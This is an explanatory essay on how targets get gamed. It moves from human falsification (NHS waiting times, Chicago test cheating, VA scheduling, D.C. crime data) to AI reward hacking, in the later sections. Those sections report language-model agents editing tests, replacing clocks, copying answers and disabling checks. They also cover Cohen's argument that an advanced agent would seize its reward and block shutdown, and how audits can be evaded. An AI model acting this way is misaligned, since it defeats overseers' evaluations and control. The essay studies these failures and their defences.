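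The American psychologist Donald Campbell described both kinds of damage in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's examples include police forces judged by the share of crimes they solve. Officers could corrupt this figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also corrupt the justice process, as well as the figure, by arranging lighter sentences for burglars who confessed to more unsolved burglaries, including some they probably hadn't committed.

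A person under a target may also respond by getting better at what the target stands for. Computer scientists draw this distinction in work on strategic classification, which studies people who adapt to a decision rule. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and picks the x′ that maximizes

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f is the value of the decision that the rule gives to someone with those features. If the changed feature causes the outcome that the rule is meant to predict, the person has improved. If the feature is only correlated with that outcome, the person has gamed the rule. A loan applicant who pays off debts becomes more likely to repay the next loan, but one who rearranges credit lines to get a better rating may be no more likely to repay than before. The lender's records are accurate in both cases. A third applicant, who forges a payslip, changes only the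 record.

### Waiting times in England

From 2001 the Department of Health gave each public health care organization in England a yearly star rating based on about 50 measures, a few of which counted most. It published the ratings, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares the reported results with the findings of inspectors and auditors.

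The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by spring 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 percent of patients on the lists had been waiting that long.

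Some of the improvement was probably real, since auditors found that shorter stays in emergency departments had made patients more satisfied. But in 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours there, while only 77 percent of surveyed patients recalled stays that short.

Staff met many of the targets by rearranging work. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry, which left those ambulances unable to answer other calls. Critics alleged that some ambulance services had moved depots from the countryside into towns, where crews could reach more patients within the eight-minute target for life-threatening emergencies.

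Others changed the figures. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of responses normally falls gradually from one minute to the next, but in the suspect services it spiked at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded responses of eight to nine minutes as faster than they were. Auditors also found that nine hospital trusts, the organizations that run hospitals, had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some adjustments came from junior staff following incorrect procedures, while others appeared deliberate.

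Bevan and Hood call all of this gaming, but only the first group of responses is gaming in the narrower sense of raising a score while leaving the measurement intact. Several practices are hard to place in either group. The rules were unclear about when the clock started for an ambulance call, and the share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. A service could exploit this vagueness without recording anything clearly false. To meet a limit on how long emergency patients waited on trolleys, some hospitals put the trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

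Gaming caused harm even when the records were accurate. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Schools under pressure to raise test scores have moved teaching time away from untested subjects and placed more pupils in special education. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), list these responses and others, including serving pupils more calories on test days. They then looked for outright cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools, using every answer given by pupils in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000.

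They combined two signs of cheating. The first is a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, since pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. If g is the class's percentile rank for its gain this year and h is its rank for the following year, both from 0 to 1, the measure is

g² + (1 − h)².

A class ranked at 0.95 this year and 0.05 the next scores 1.81. A class with an excellent teacher might rank at 0.95 in both years and score only 0.91.

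The second sign is a suspicious pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to change the same run of questions on many answer sheets, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have occurred by chance. They also measured how similar the pupils' answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

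An honest class can have either suspicious answer patterns or a suspicious rise and fall in scores. Among classes with ordinary answer patterns, the rise and fall became only slightly more common as answers became more suspicious. It was much more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the gradual trend from the ordinary classes to these classes and attributed the excess above it to cheating. They estimated that staff cheated on at least one of four tests in 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

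The method misses a lot of cheating. When the researchers changed three consecutive answers for a quarter of a simulated class, it detected the change only 4 percent of the time. It also can't distinguish between a teacher who altered the sheets, one who read out answers during the test and one who taught the questions in advance. But it rarely flags honest teachers. When a simulated good teacher raised the scores of half the class by six questions, the method wrongly flagged cheating only 2 percent of the time.

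In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classrooms under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table shows how much reading scores had risen since the previous year, both on the original test and on the retest a few weeks later.

| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Weak teachers suspected of cheating | 16.6 | 7.8 |
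| Large gains but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected classes lost more than half of their gains, while the classes with apparently good teachers kept theirs. The second row includes classes whose original gain was close to the city average of 14.3, so false scores aren't always unusually high.

Jacob and Levitt left out one practice that seemed common. In many classes, nearly every sheet ended with a long run of the same letter. There was no penalty for guessing, so filling in blanks could only help. The finished sheets would look the same whether a teacher had told pupils to do this, which would be a test-taking strategy, or had filled in the blanks after collecting the sheets, which would be falsification.

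### Hidden queues and reclassified crimes

In US veterans' hospitals, staff could falsify a waiting time while booking an appointment. Schedulers entered the date a patient wanted to be seen, and the software counted the days from that date to the appointment. If a veteran asked for 1 March and the first free slot was 10 April, the wait was 40 days, but a scheduler could record it as zero by entering 10 April as the desired date.

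Employee performance contracts in the Phoenix VA hospital system included a goal of scheduling appointments within 14 days. After complaints about the system, investigators interviewed 79 employees involved in scheduling. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) reports that 30 of them said they had used the wrong desired date, which produced false waits of zero days. Another 11 said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or been told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date.

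Other patients never entered the official figures. About 1,400 veterans were on the official electronic waiting list for primary care, but investigators found over 3,500 more who were waiting but not on it, many of them on unofficial lists. Some staff kept printouts of patients' details in their desks for days or weeks. Veterans left off the official list risked never getting an appointment. The investigators identified 28 patients with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths.

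The police department in Washington, D.C., publishes a daily crime report covering nine categories of felony. For the House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), Republican committee staff interviewed eight current and suspended police commanders, who described pressure, and sometimes direct instructions, to reclassify offences so that they would not appear in the report. After a shooting that injured nobody, one commander reported an assault with a dangerous weapon. A superior called back to say that it sounded like endangerment with a firearm, which the public figures leave out. The commander asked whether this was a question or an order, and the superior replied that it was endangerment with a firearm. Campbell had noted the same practice of recording crimes under less serious headings during Richard Nixon's campaign against crime half a century earlier.

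The Washington case is politically contested. President Trump sent federal forces to the city in August 2025, citing high crime, and opponents responded by citing the falling official figures. House Oversight Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) argues that crime had fallen significantly since 2023 and that the inquiry was meant to protect the administration. Both parties' main claims could be true, since crime can fall while officials exaggerate the fall. The commanders' testimony shows how some incidents changed category, but not how much this changed the citywide trend. By April 2026, the department had promised to audit crime reports, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), and had finished an internal investigation, according to the committee's *Comer Demands All Records from Completed Internal Investigation*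 (2026).

### What tips people into falsifying

In all these cases, the people under pressure, or their colleagues, also produced the record. Ambulance services timed their own responses, schedulers entered the dates, and police officers chose the category of offence. The Chicago data allow estimates of how much such access matters, along with several other circumstances:

| Circumstance | Difference in the estimated rate of cheating |
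|---|---|
| Teachers give the test to their own pupils | About 50 percent higher |
| The class mixes two grades, which take different tests | 65 percent lower |
| The share of pupils whose scores count officially is 10 percentage points higher | About 20 percent higher |
| The class's earlier achievement is one standard deviation below average | 23 percent higher |

These figures compare existing classrooms and don't come from experiments. Only third-grade teachers could test their own pupils, for example, so the first figure may partly reflect something else about third grade. The result for mixed classes is easier to interpret, because a teacher who alters two different tests has to work from two sets of correct answers. This extra work seems to have prevented much of the cheating, even though nobody imposed a harsher punishment.

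People also seem more likely to cheat when a target is hard to reach honestly. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum. In classes one standard deviation below average, one of these policies raised the rate of cheating by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, compared with an average rate of 1.1 percent on any one test. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. The threat of closing and restaffing schools was enough to increase cheating, as the city did not carry it out at any elementary school on probation during those years.

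Weak classes had more to lose under the new rules and less chance of passing honestly, so these figures don't separate the effect of stakes from that of difficulty. The ambulance data provide some evidence about difficulty, because the false times appear to have come mainly from responses that missed the target by less than a minute, where a small change to the record turned a failure into a success. Jacob and Levitt likewise warn that rules with a sharp cutoff encourage cheating.

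Norms are harder to measure. Chicago classes that cheated on the test in one other subject were about ten times as likely to cheat on a given test as classes that cheated in no other subject, and classes that cheated in all three others were about 50 times as likely. Cheating also clustered within schools. These patterns might mean that people who have falsified one record find the next easier, or that teachers copy their colleagues, but a single administrator could also have altered answer sheets from several classes.

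Bevan and Hood divide health care providers into four types. "Saints" report their own failures, as one London hospital did when it suspended its heart and lung transplants after two runs of bad results. "Honest triers" neither volunteer bad news nor hide it. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but exploit the targets when they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. Bevan and Hood suspect that targets turn saints and honest triers into gamers, because they see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. They could not estimate how common each type was, since nobody had systematically audited the data.

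Managers can also discourage honest reporting. The Washington commanders testified that their chief humiliated those who reported rises in crime, and that some lost their posts immediately after a bad report. In Phoenix, executives knew that staff were using improper scheduling practices, and two internal reviews had already found violations. In May 2013 a senior official nevertheless waived that year's requirement that hospital directors certify their compliance with the scheduling rules.

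None of these investigations varied the chance of an audit to see whether people falsified less, so the case for auditing as a deterrent rests on how long falsification lasted without it. Three of the nine English trusts had adjusted their waiting lists for three years or more, and five of the nine cases were discovered only after pressure from outsiders. Bevan and Hood recommend regular audits of the underlying data, in-person visits and some randomness in monitoring, such as speed cameras whose locations drivers may know without knowing whether they are switched on.

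Statistical checks work best on people who don't know about them. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, appeared to stop killing when he had reason to think he was under suspicion. A later analysis showed that monitoring death rates could have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood argue that if Shipman had known the threshold, he would probably have kept his figures below it. Jacob and Levitt's method has the same weakness, since a teacher who knows about it can change scattered answers instead of a block. In their simulations, the method was worse at detecting this kind of cheating unless it was extreme.

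### How far machines resemble people under targets

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) propose in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that one mechanism underlies proxy failures in economics, ecology, machine learning and other fields. They argue that whenever incentives or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy worse, though the failure is often only partial. The Chicago figures fit this description, since every teacher under the new rules had some reason to want higher scores, yet the method found serious cheating in only about one classroom in twenty.

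People and machines under the same pressure may respond differently, because some of what restrains people has no direct equivalent in a machine. Working from a second set of answers is tedious for a teacher with a pencil, but a program can do it with very little computation. A flat wage works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because people are already somewhat willing to do the job, while an agent trained from scratch on a constant reward learns nothing about the task.

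Audits also influence people by putting their careers at risk. Chicago used the retests to start disciplinary action against teachers, principals and other staff, which gives teachers who want to keep their jobs a reason to be careful. An AI agent has no salary or pension to lose. Its developers can penalize it in training when an audit catches it cheating, but that makes the audit part of the score, and the agent can raise its score either by behaving honestly or by avoiding detection.

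## How reach changes the severity of failure

An agent that can avoid detection can give itself any score. The earlier example with normal errors, in which the highest-scoring of 100 options had an average score U of 3.55 and an average true value V of 1.77, gives a rough idea of the resulting loss.

If we add one option that does no useful work but writes a score of 10 into the record, the optimizer will pick it almost every time, because an ordinary option scores above 10 less than once in a trillion draws. The new option's true value is 0, so the expected true value of the pick falls from 1.77 to 0, the same as choosing at random.

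### Observing a high score and setting one

If an honest option ever scored 10, it would be worth 5 on average, because half of an honest score is real value. The added option has the same score and is worth nothing. Honest scores carry information about value because value helps to cause them, whereas the added option would score 10 whatever it was worth. Causal notation marks the difference by writing do(U = 10) when someone sets the score directly:

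E[V | U = 10] = 5, but E[V | do(U = 10)] = 0.

Once the added option is available, better search and better measurement no longer help:

| Situation | True value of the pick, honest options only | True value with the added option |
|---|---|---|
| 100 options | 1.77 | 0 |
| 10,000 options | 2.72 | 0 |
| 100 options and a scorer that makes no errors | 2.51 | 0 |

The optimizer would need about 900 billion honest options for an even chance that one of them beats a score of 10.

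The result is 0 only because the tampering in this example is harmless in itself. If the tampering also deleted the newspaper's archive and had a true value of −5, the optimizer would still choose it. With a fixed list, designers can find the worst case by checking every option. If an agent can also act outside the list, the loss depends on what the agent does to get the score, which the score does not measure.

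### More tools and less evaluation

Giving an agent more tools extends its reach. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang argue that this makes failures worse even if the agent leaves the evaluator alone. In their model, an agent's work has N dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and brevity, and the evaluator measures only K of them. The agent divides a limited budget of effort among all N. The weight it gives to dimension i is

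λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluator measures it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if not.

Here wᵢ is how much the dimension matters to the designer, and rᵢ is how strongly the evaluator rewards it. λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the score, rather than the true goal, drives the agent.

Their first proposition extends Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about employees to AI. They prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into unmeasured dimensions, and that the true value of its work is lower than it could be.

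The second proposition concerns an agent with T tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, such as whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the output of one is a suitable input for the other. If a fraction α of all pairs interact, then

N ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2.

Each dimension takes some minimum amount of engineering work to measure, so if total evaluation work grows more slowly than T², the measured share K/N falls towards zero as the number of tools T grows. If every pair of tools interacts and engineers can measure five dimensions per tool, they cover 50 of 55 dimensions with 10 tools, 500 of 5,050 with 100 tools, and 5,000 of 500,500 (about 1 percent) with 1,000 tools.

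Wang and Huang also include in this proposition that the distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage. Their proof assumes that less coverage always means more distortion, which the first proposition does not establish. A simple case of their model contradicts it. Let every dimension matter equally, let the evaluator reward each measured dimension by exactly as much as it matters, and let quality be the square root of effort. The loss of true value is then:

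| Share of dimensions measured | Loss if score and true goal count equally (λ = ½) | Loss if only the score counts (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1.2 percent | 5 percent |
| One third | 5.7 percent | 42 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.5 percent | 68 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 90 percent |

In the middle column, the loss peaks and then shrinks, because an evaluator that measures almost nothing draws little effort away from what it doesn't measure. The right-hand column behaves as Wang and Huang expect, but their model excludes λ = 1. The loss can also grow when λ is not 1, if the evaluator rewards its few measured dimensions more and more heavily. Giving an agent more tools is therefore most dangerous when the agent cares little about the true goal or its training puts a great deal of reward on a few measurements.

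Wang and Huang's axiom about tools is open to question, although they call their axioms undeniable. It assumes that a constant fraction, α, of all pairs of tools interact, however many tools there are. They reject α = 0 because the tools would then be fully independent. But if each new tool interacts with five others, no tool is independent, yet the fraction of interacting pairs shrinks towards zero. The number of dimensions then grows only in proportion to the number of tools, so evaluation can keep pace. Counting dimensions also gives them all equal weight, although the unmeasured 99 percent may matter very little.

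Another objection is that a single evaluator could judge the agent's whole performance, including interactions. Wang and Huang reply that such an evaluator returns one number, so K = 1 and the agent gets feedback in only one direction. But their own true goal is also one number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an evaluator that returned this sum would give the agent the right incentives. As Wahi points out, a single score can perfectly represent the ordering that a task requires. The difficulty is building an evaluator that detects a bad interaction between two tools and weights it correctly, which has little to do with the number of outputs. Even a perfect evaluator would not help if the agent writes its own score.

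### A conjectured threshold for attacking the evaluation

The two propositions assume the evaluation is fixed. Wang and Huang add two conjectures about an agent that can spend part of its budget B making its work harder to evaluate. If it spends m on this, it has B − m left for the work, and the evaluator covers fewer dimensions.

One conjecture is that there is a threshold, B*, in the agent's budget. Below it, the agent puts all its effort into the work, because the first units of effort improve quality a great deal. As its budget grows, extra effort on the work improves quality less and less, until the agent gains more by degrading the evaluation. A second conjecture is that a more capable agent may leave the designer worse off, at least over some range above the threshold.

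Wang and Huang do not claim to have proved either conjecture. The argument for a threshold depends on the net benefit of manipulation rising steadily with the budget, which they have not shown in general. They also assume that evaluators' coverage never grows as agents become more capable, because capable agents produce more complicated work. That is plausible, but a capable agent might also explain its work more clearly.

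A bigger gap in the argument is that Wang and Huang don't derive what the agent gains from weakening the evaluator. In the basic model, the agent loses reward when the evaluator stops measuring a dimension, so it has no reason to cause this. The conjectures therefore need some extra payoff from gaming a weakened evaluator.

### Larger sets of behaviour and longer distances

Wahi treats reach more abstractly, as the set of policies (rules for producing outputs) that an optimizer could arrive at. A policy's gap is its expected proxy score minus its expected true reward. If one optimizer can reach every policy that another can, the first optimizer's largest possible gap is at least as large as the second's. The log-editing ranker can do anything the order-only ranker can, so its worst case is at least as bad. By the same reasoning, its best case is at least as good, because it could use its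 write access only to remove duplicate clicks.

This comparison requires one set to contain the other. An optimizer that can move further from its starting behaviour, measured by KL divergence, may have a smaller gap, so distance alone cannot rank optimizers. Limiting the distance does put an upper limit on the gap if designers know that the gap cannot exceed some value at that distance.

Wahi's counterexample has three outputs that are equally likely at the start. All three have a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1. Each optimizer can either keep the starting policy or move to one other:

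| Optimizer | Probabilities of the three outputs after moving | Distance from the start | Largest gap available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.333, by not moving |
| B | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

Optimizer A can move about twenty times as far as Optimizer B, but only away from the output that the proxy overrates. Optimizer B can move a short way towards it. The true reward is 0 throughout, so quality never falls, and the example illustrates only the size of the gap between the proxy and the true reward.

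Wahi's earlier five-output example does include such losses. Besides best-of-n, Wahi tried a restricted method, as a stand-in for rewriting a prompt, that could shift the probabilities in only one way and by a limited amount. When the scorer overrated two rare outputs, the restricted method could hardly reach them, so it ended with a true reward of 0.60, while best-of-n fell towards 0.10. When the scorer overrated the common, worthless output, the limits didn't protect the method because that output was close to its starting point. It ended at 0.04, far below the 0.31 of a random draw.

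Small changes can also have large effects in practice. Wahi reports that an automatic process revised a production system's prompt so that its answers used an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of answers whose reasoning the judge passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

These comparisons hold the environment fixed. Wahi notes that giving a system access to files changes the problem if it exposes the answer key, even though it may look like a small edit to the system's instructions. Adding the option that writes a score of 10 is a change of this kind. The designer could not have foreseen it using any measure of distance within the original 100 options.

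### The argument that an advanced agent would seize its reward

An agent with wide enough reach might tamper with its reward even when its designers can measure exactly what they want. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from the fact that a reward is a message about the world. An agent may conclude that its designers wanted it to bring about the message itself, and no observation can prove this wrong.

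In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses explain everything the agent has seen so far: the reward is the number on the box, or the reward is the number the camera sees. An agent that believes the first will try to improve the world, while one that believes the second will try to control what the camera sees.

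In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
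5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

Under the first four, the agent runs a test, for example by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, so it rejects the hypothesis about the box.

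The last two assumptions, 5 and 6, make this failure catastrophic. People would switch off an agent that merely covered its camera, which would end its rewards. Its best long-term plan is therefore to make sure that nobody can interfere, and the two assumptions imply that it could succeed. Cohen argues that it would then keep using resources to make its reward slightly more secure, for instance against comets, while people need some of those resources to grow food. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

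The best-known objection is that such an agent might not want reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that training strengthens whatever thoughts led to a reward. If those thoughts were about reward, the agent may come to value reward, but it could also come to value other things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

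Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the early scores to work out what counts as success and then pursue it, which in Cohen's view amounts to deliberately maximizing reward. The example shows that a capable agent must learn from its score. But an agent could treat the score as evidence of what the game's designers intended, and then it would have no interest in a score it had forged. The reply therefore doesn't establish what the agent would do once it found a way to cheat.

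Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for an agent that knows only chess, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell. But an agent that works in the real world already has to understand computers and cameras, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

Designers might try to rule out the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees by covering the camera themselves and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. The agent could then believe that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, which fits the new evidence just as well. Cohen thinks many such exceptions might eventually make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like researchers to test this.

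Developers can deliberately make the other assumptions fail. The fourth assumption fails if an agent optimizes only its next few rewards, because an experiment may then sacrifice too much reward to be worthwhile. To make the fifth fail, Cohen proposes sealing the agent and its human operator in together for a whole episode and ending the episode if anything threatens the seal. But Cohen expects few developers to accept such limits unless this particular danger worries them. Even with deliberately optimistic estimates, the essay's figure is only a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent run by careless developers violates at least one assumption.

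The conclusion also doesn't cover every kind of AI. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction.

### When more reach does less harm

Tampering can be less harmful than gaming. In the earlier example where errors tended to be larger for worse options, the highest-scoring of 100 options was worth −1.02 on average. Adding one option that sets its own score to 10 and is worth 0 raises the expected value to about 0, because that option wins 99.8 percent of the time. Similarly, a ranker that forges a million clicks can score well without giving readers a taste for celebrity stories. The publisher loses its measurement, but readers may be better off than with a ranker that shapes their tastes.

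For the same reason, an AI that only wants a high score may be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving such an AI what it wants, so that its unintended motives compete less with its intended ones. Developers can have a grader assign the high score with little effort and without changing the deployed model.

In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, concedes that satisfied AIs might try less hard, and that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be likely to take control. This agrees with Cohen's point about comets. An agent leaves the world alone after tampering only if it is content with its score or doesn't plan far enough ahead to protect that score. Some closely related motives are also harder to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes AIs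 that seek influence through being deployed, or seek a close cause of that influence. It argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make these motives plausible.

People may also notice tampering sooner than gaming, because tampering leaves false records that they can check. If the designer in the first example investigated every score above 6, honest picks would cause a false alarm only about once in 900 runs, and a score of 10 would always trigger an investigation. But an agent that knew the limit could write 5.9 instead and still win almost every time.

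Wahi describes a trap that doesn't depend on the size of the score. Developers include a test case with a deliberately wrong official answer. An honest solution should fail it, so a pass suggests the system has seen the hidden answers. A pass can also come from coincidence or an unrelated bug, and a system that cheats selectively may avoid the trap.

Noticing tampering helps only if people can still stop it. Cohen warns that an advanced agent could start a second program to protect its reward before anyone became suspicious, and switching off the original agent would not stop that program. Cohen doubts that a less capable but far-sighted agent would tamper visibly, since people would shut it down. This reasoning doesn't apply to agents that plan less carefully, and current language-model agents have tampered in tests with no prospect of keeping control.

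Finally, tampering is less attractive if honest work scores nearly as well. Suppose the added option can write a score of only 3 into the record. The best of the 100 honest options then beats it 82 percent of the time, and the expected true value is 1.52 instead of 0. Better search helps again, since with 1,000 honest options the added one almost never wins. Similarly, Chicago's new penalties increased cheating in weak classes but not significantly in strong ones, which could pass honestly. Wang and Huang conjecture the reverse, that tampering begins once an agent is capable enough.

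Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build an agent on this principle. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward could be as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of high rewards from familiar behaviour, it sees little to gain from an unfamiliar scheme and much to lose. Suppose L is 1,000 and honest work earns 0.95. A scheme that promises a reward of 1 is worth trying only if the agent puts the chance of getting −1,000 instead below about 1 in 20,000. If honest work earned only 0.2, the agent would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 1,250.

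When the agent predicts a reward of −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person or another AI. It also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn what else works. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that its own optimizing never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused one. So if tampering is simple enough to describe and no mentor ever tampers, the agent won't either, no matter how much it can affect.

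The proofs apply to an idealized agent that no computer can run exactly, and the protection comes from its deliberately pessimistic starting beliefs. An ordinary reward maximizer that expected a reward of 0.95 from honest work and 1, without risk, from tampering would tamper for the extra 0.05.

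## What language-model agents do when the score is within reach

Language-model agents are not ideal reward maximizers, so researchers have to observe what they do. Many agents work with a command line, a file system and sometimes the internet, and in some tests the scoring code is in the same workspace. Researchers can rerun the same model after removing a file permission or a network connection, which shows how much of its behaviour depends on that access. Most of the tests involve programming or computer security, where a program decides whether the agent has succeeded.

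### Sorting the early cases

In June 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that leading models were cheating on its tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts that some replaced the function that tells the time, which misled the program that scored them. According to NIST, the US standards institute, METR had observed in January that models modified tests and scoring code and obtained existing answers used to check their work.

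Replacing the clock or editing the tests is tampering. Looking up a known answer is harder to classify, because it doesn't alter the evaluator or its records, but the rules often forbid it, so it isn't quite gaming either. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, also lists retrieving known solutions separately from changing the evaluation software.

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman described cheating that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had found in its old test records. CAISI searched the records with a language model, and people checked each case of successful cheating. Each percentage below is a lower bound on the share of all runs on a benchmark that succeeded by cheating.

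| What the agent did | Type | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Found a published walkthrough or answer to a security puzzle | Answer retrieval | 0.3 percent |
| Read a later version of the software, in which someone had fixed the bug | Answer retrieval | 0.1 percent |
| Disabled a check in the code it was repairing | Gaming | 0.2 percent |
| Crashed a server by flooding it with data instead of exploiting the intended weakness | Gaming | 4.8 percent |
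| Edited the tests | Attempted tampering | Never |
| Tried to make the tests load a newer version of the software | Attempted tampering | Never |

All the successful cases of cheating left the measurement intact. The attempts at tampering failed because the scoring system restores the test files before grading, so the agents' changes to those files couldn't affect the score. CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. The number of successes therefore depends on the evaluator's defences as well as on what the agents attempt.

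### The same models with less access

To measure how readily agents cheat, Zhong and colleagues made honest success impossible. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told eight models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were wrong, so any run that passed counted as cheating.

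GPT-5 passed 76 percent of these tasks when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54 percent when the tests contradicted one another. On short programming problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 percent. The models also cheated in different ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their cheating runs on the contradictory tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, which included leaving the tests unchanged and writing code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected value.

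The researchers then varied the agents' access to the tests. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. When they let the agents read the tests but not change them, performance on the original tasks recovered. Read-only access worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop models from writing special cases to pass the tests, since that only requires reading them.

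*RewardHackingAgents* compared four levels of access using two small open models, TinyLlama and Qwen. The agents trained classifiers and could edit the script that reported the classifiers' accuracy. Their edits compromised half of the episodes when the score came from their own copy of the script. When the researchers computed the score with a clean copy outside the workspace, no edit succeeded, but the median run took 25 to 31 percent longer.

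Protecting the script did not block a second route, reading the test data during training. The language models never tried this, but a scripted attacker did and succeeded every time until the researchers also blocked access to the test data.

In these experiments, the agents either faced an impossible task or could edit the evaluator directly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) instead gave 13 models tasks they could solve honestly, such as cleaning data, tracing faults in server logs and speeding up a program. The agents had a command line, Python and a file system, but no internet. In the ordinary version, some grading-related files were near the task files, which Thaman considers common in public benchmarks.

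Fixed rules flagged a run if its log showed that the agent had, for example, edited a verification script, forged an intermediate result or looked at precomputed answers. In one run, o3 had to extract records from a 50-megabyte log. It found the answers in a neighbouring file and copied them in two steps, while solving the task honestly takes about eight. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and judged that three of the flagged runs should not have been flagged.

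Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8 percent. Every model had the same tools, so access alone does not explain these differences. DeepSeek-V3 shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, and its exploit rate was only 0.6 percent.

Thaman classified 19 percent of the exploits as tampering and 31 percent as skipping or forging steps. Forging a record that the grader relies on also counts as tampering in the sense used for the news page's click log, so tampering in that sense makes up between about 19 and 50 percent of the exploits.

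Thaman then tested four ways of hardening the environment, separately and together:

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 percent |
| Random names or codes that must carry through from step to step | 5.2 percent |
| A check on each step | 4.4 percent |
| No access to files the task doesn't require | 4.1 percent |
| Grader outside the agent's workspace, with strict rules for reading its output | 3.8 percent |
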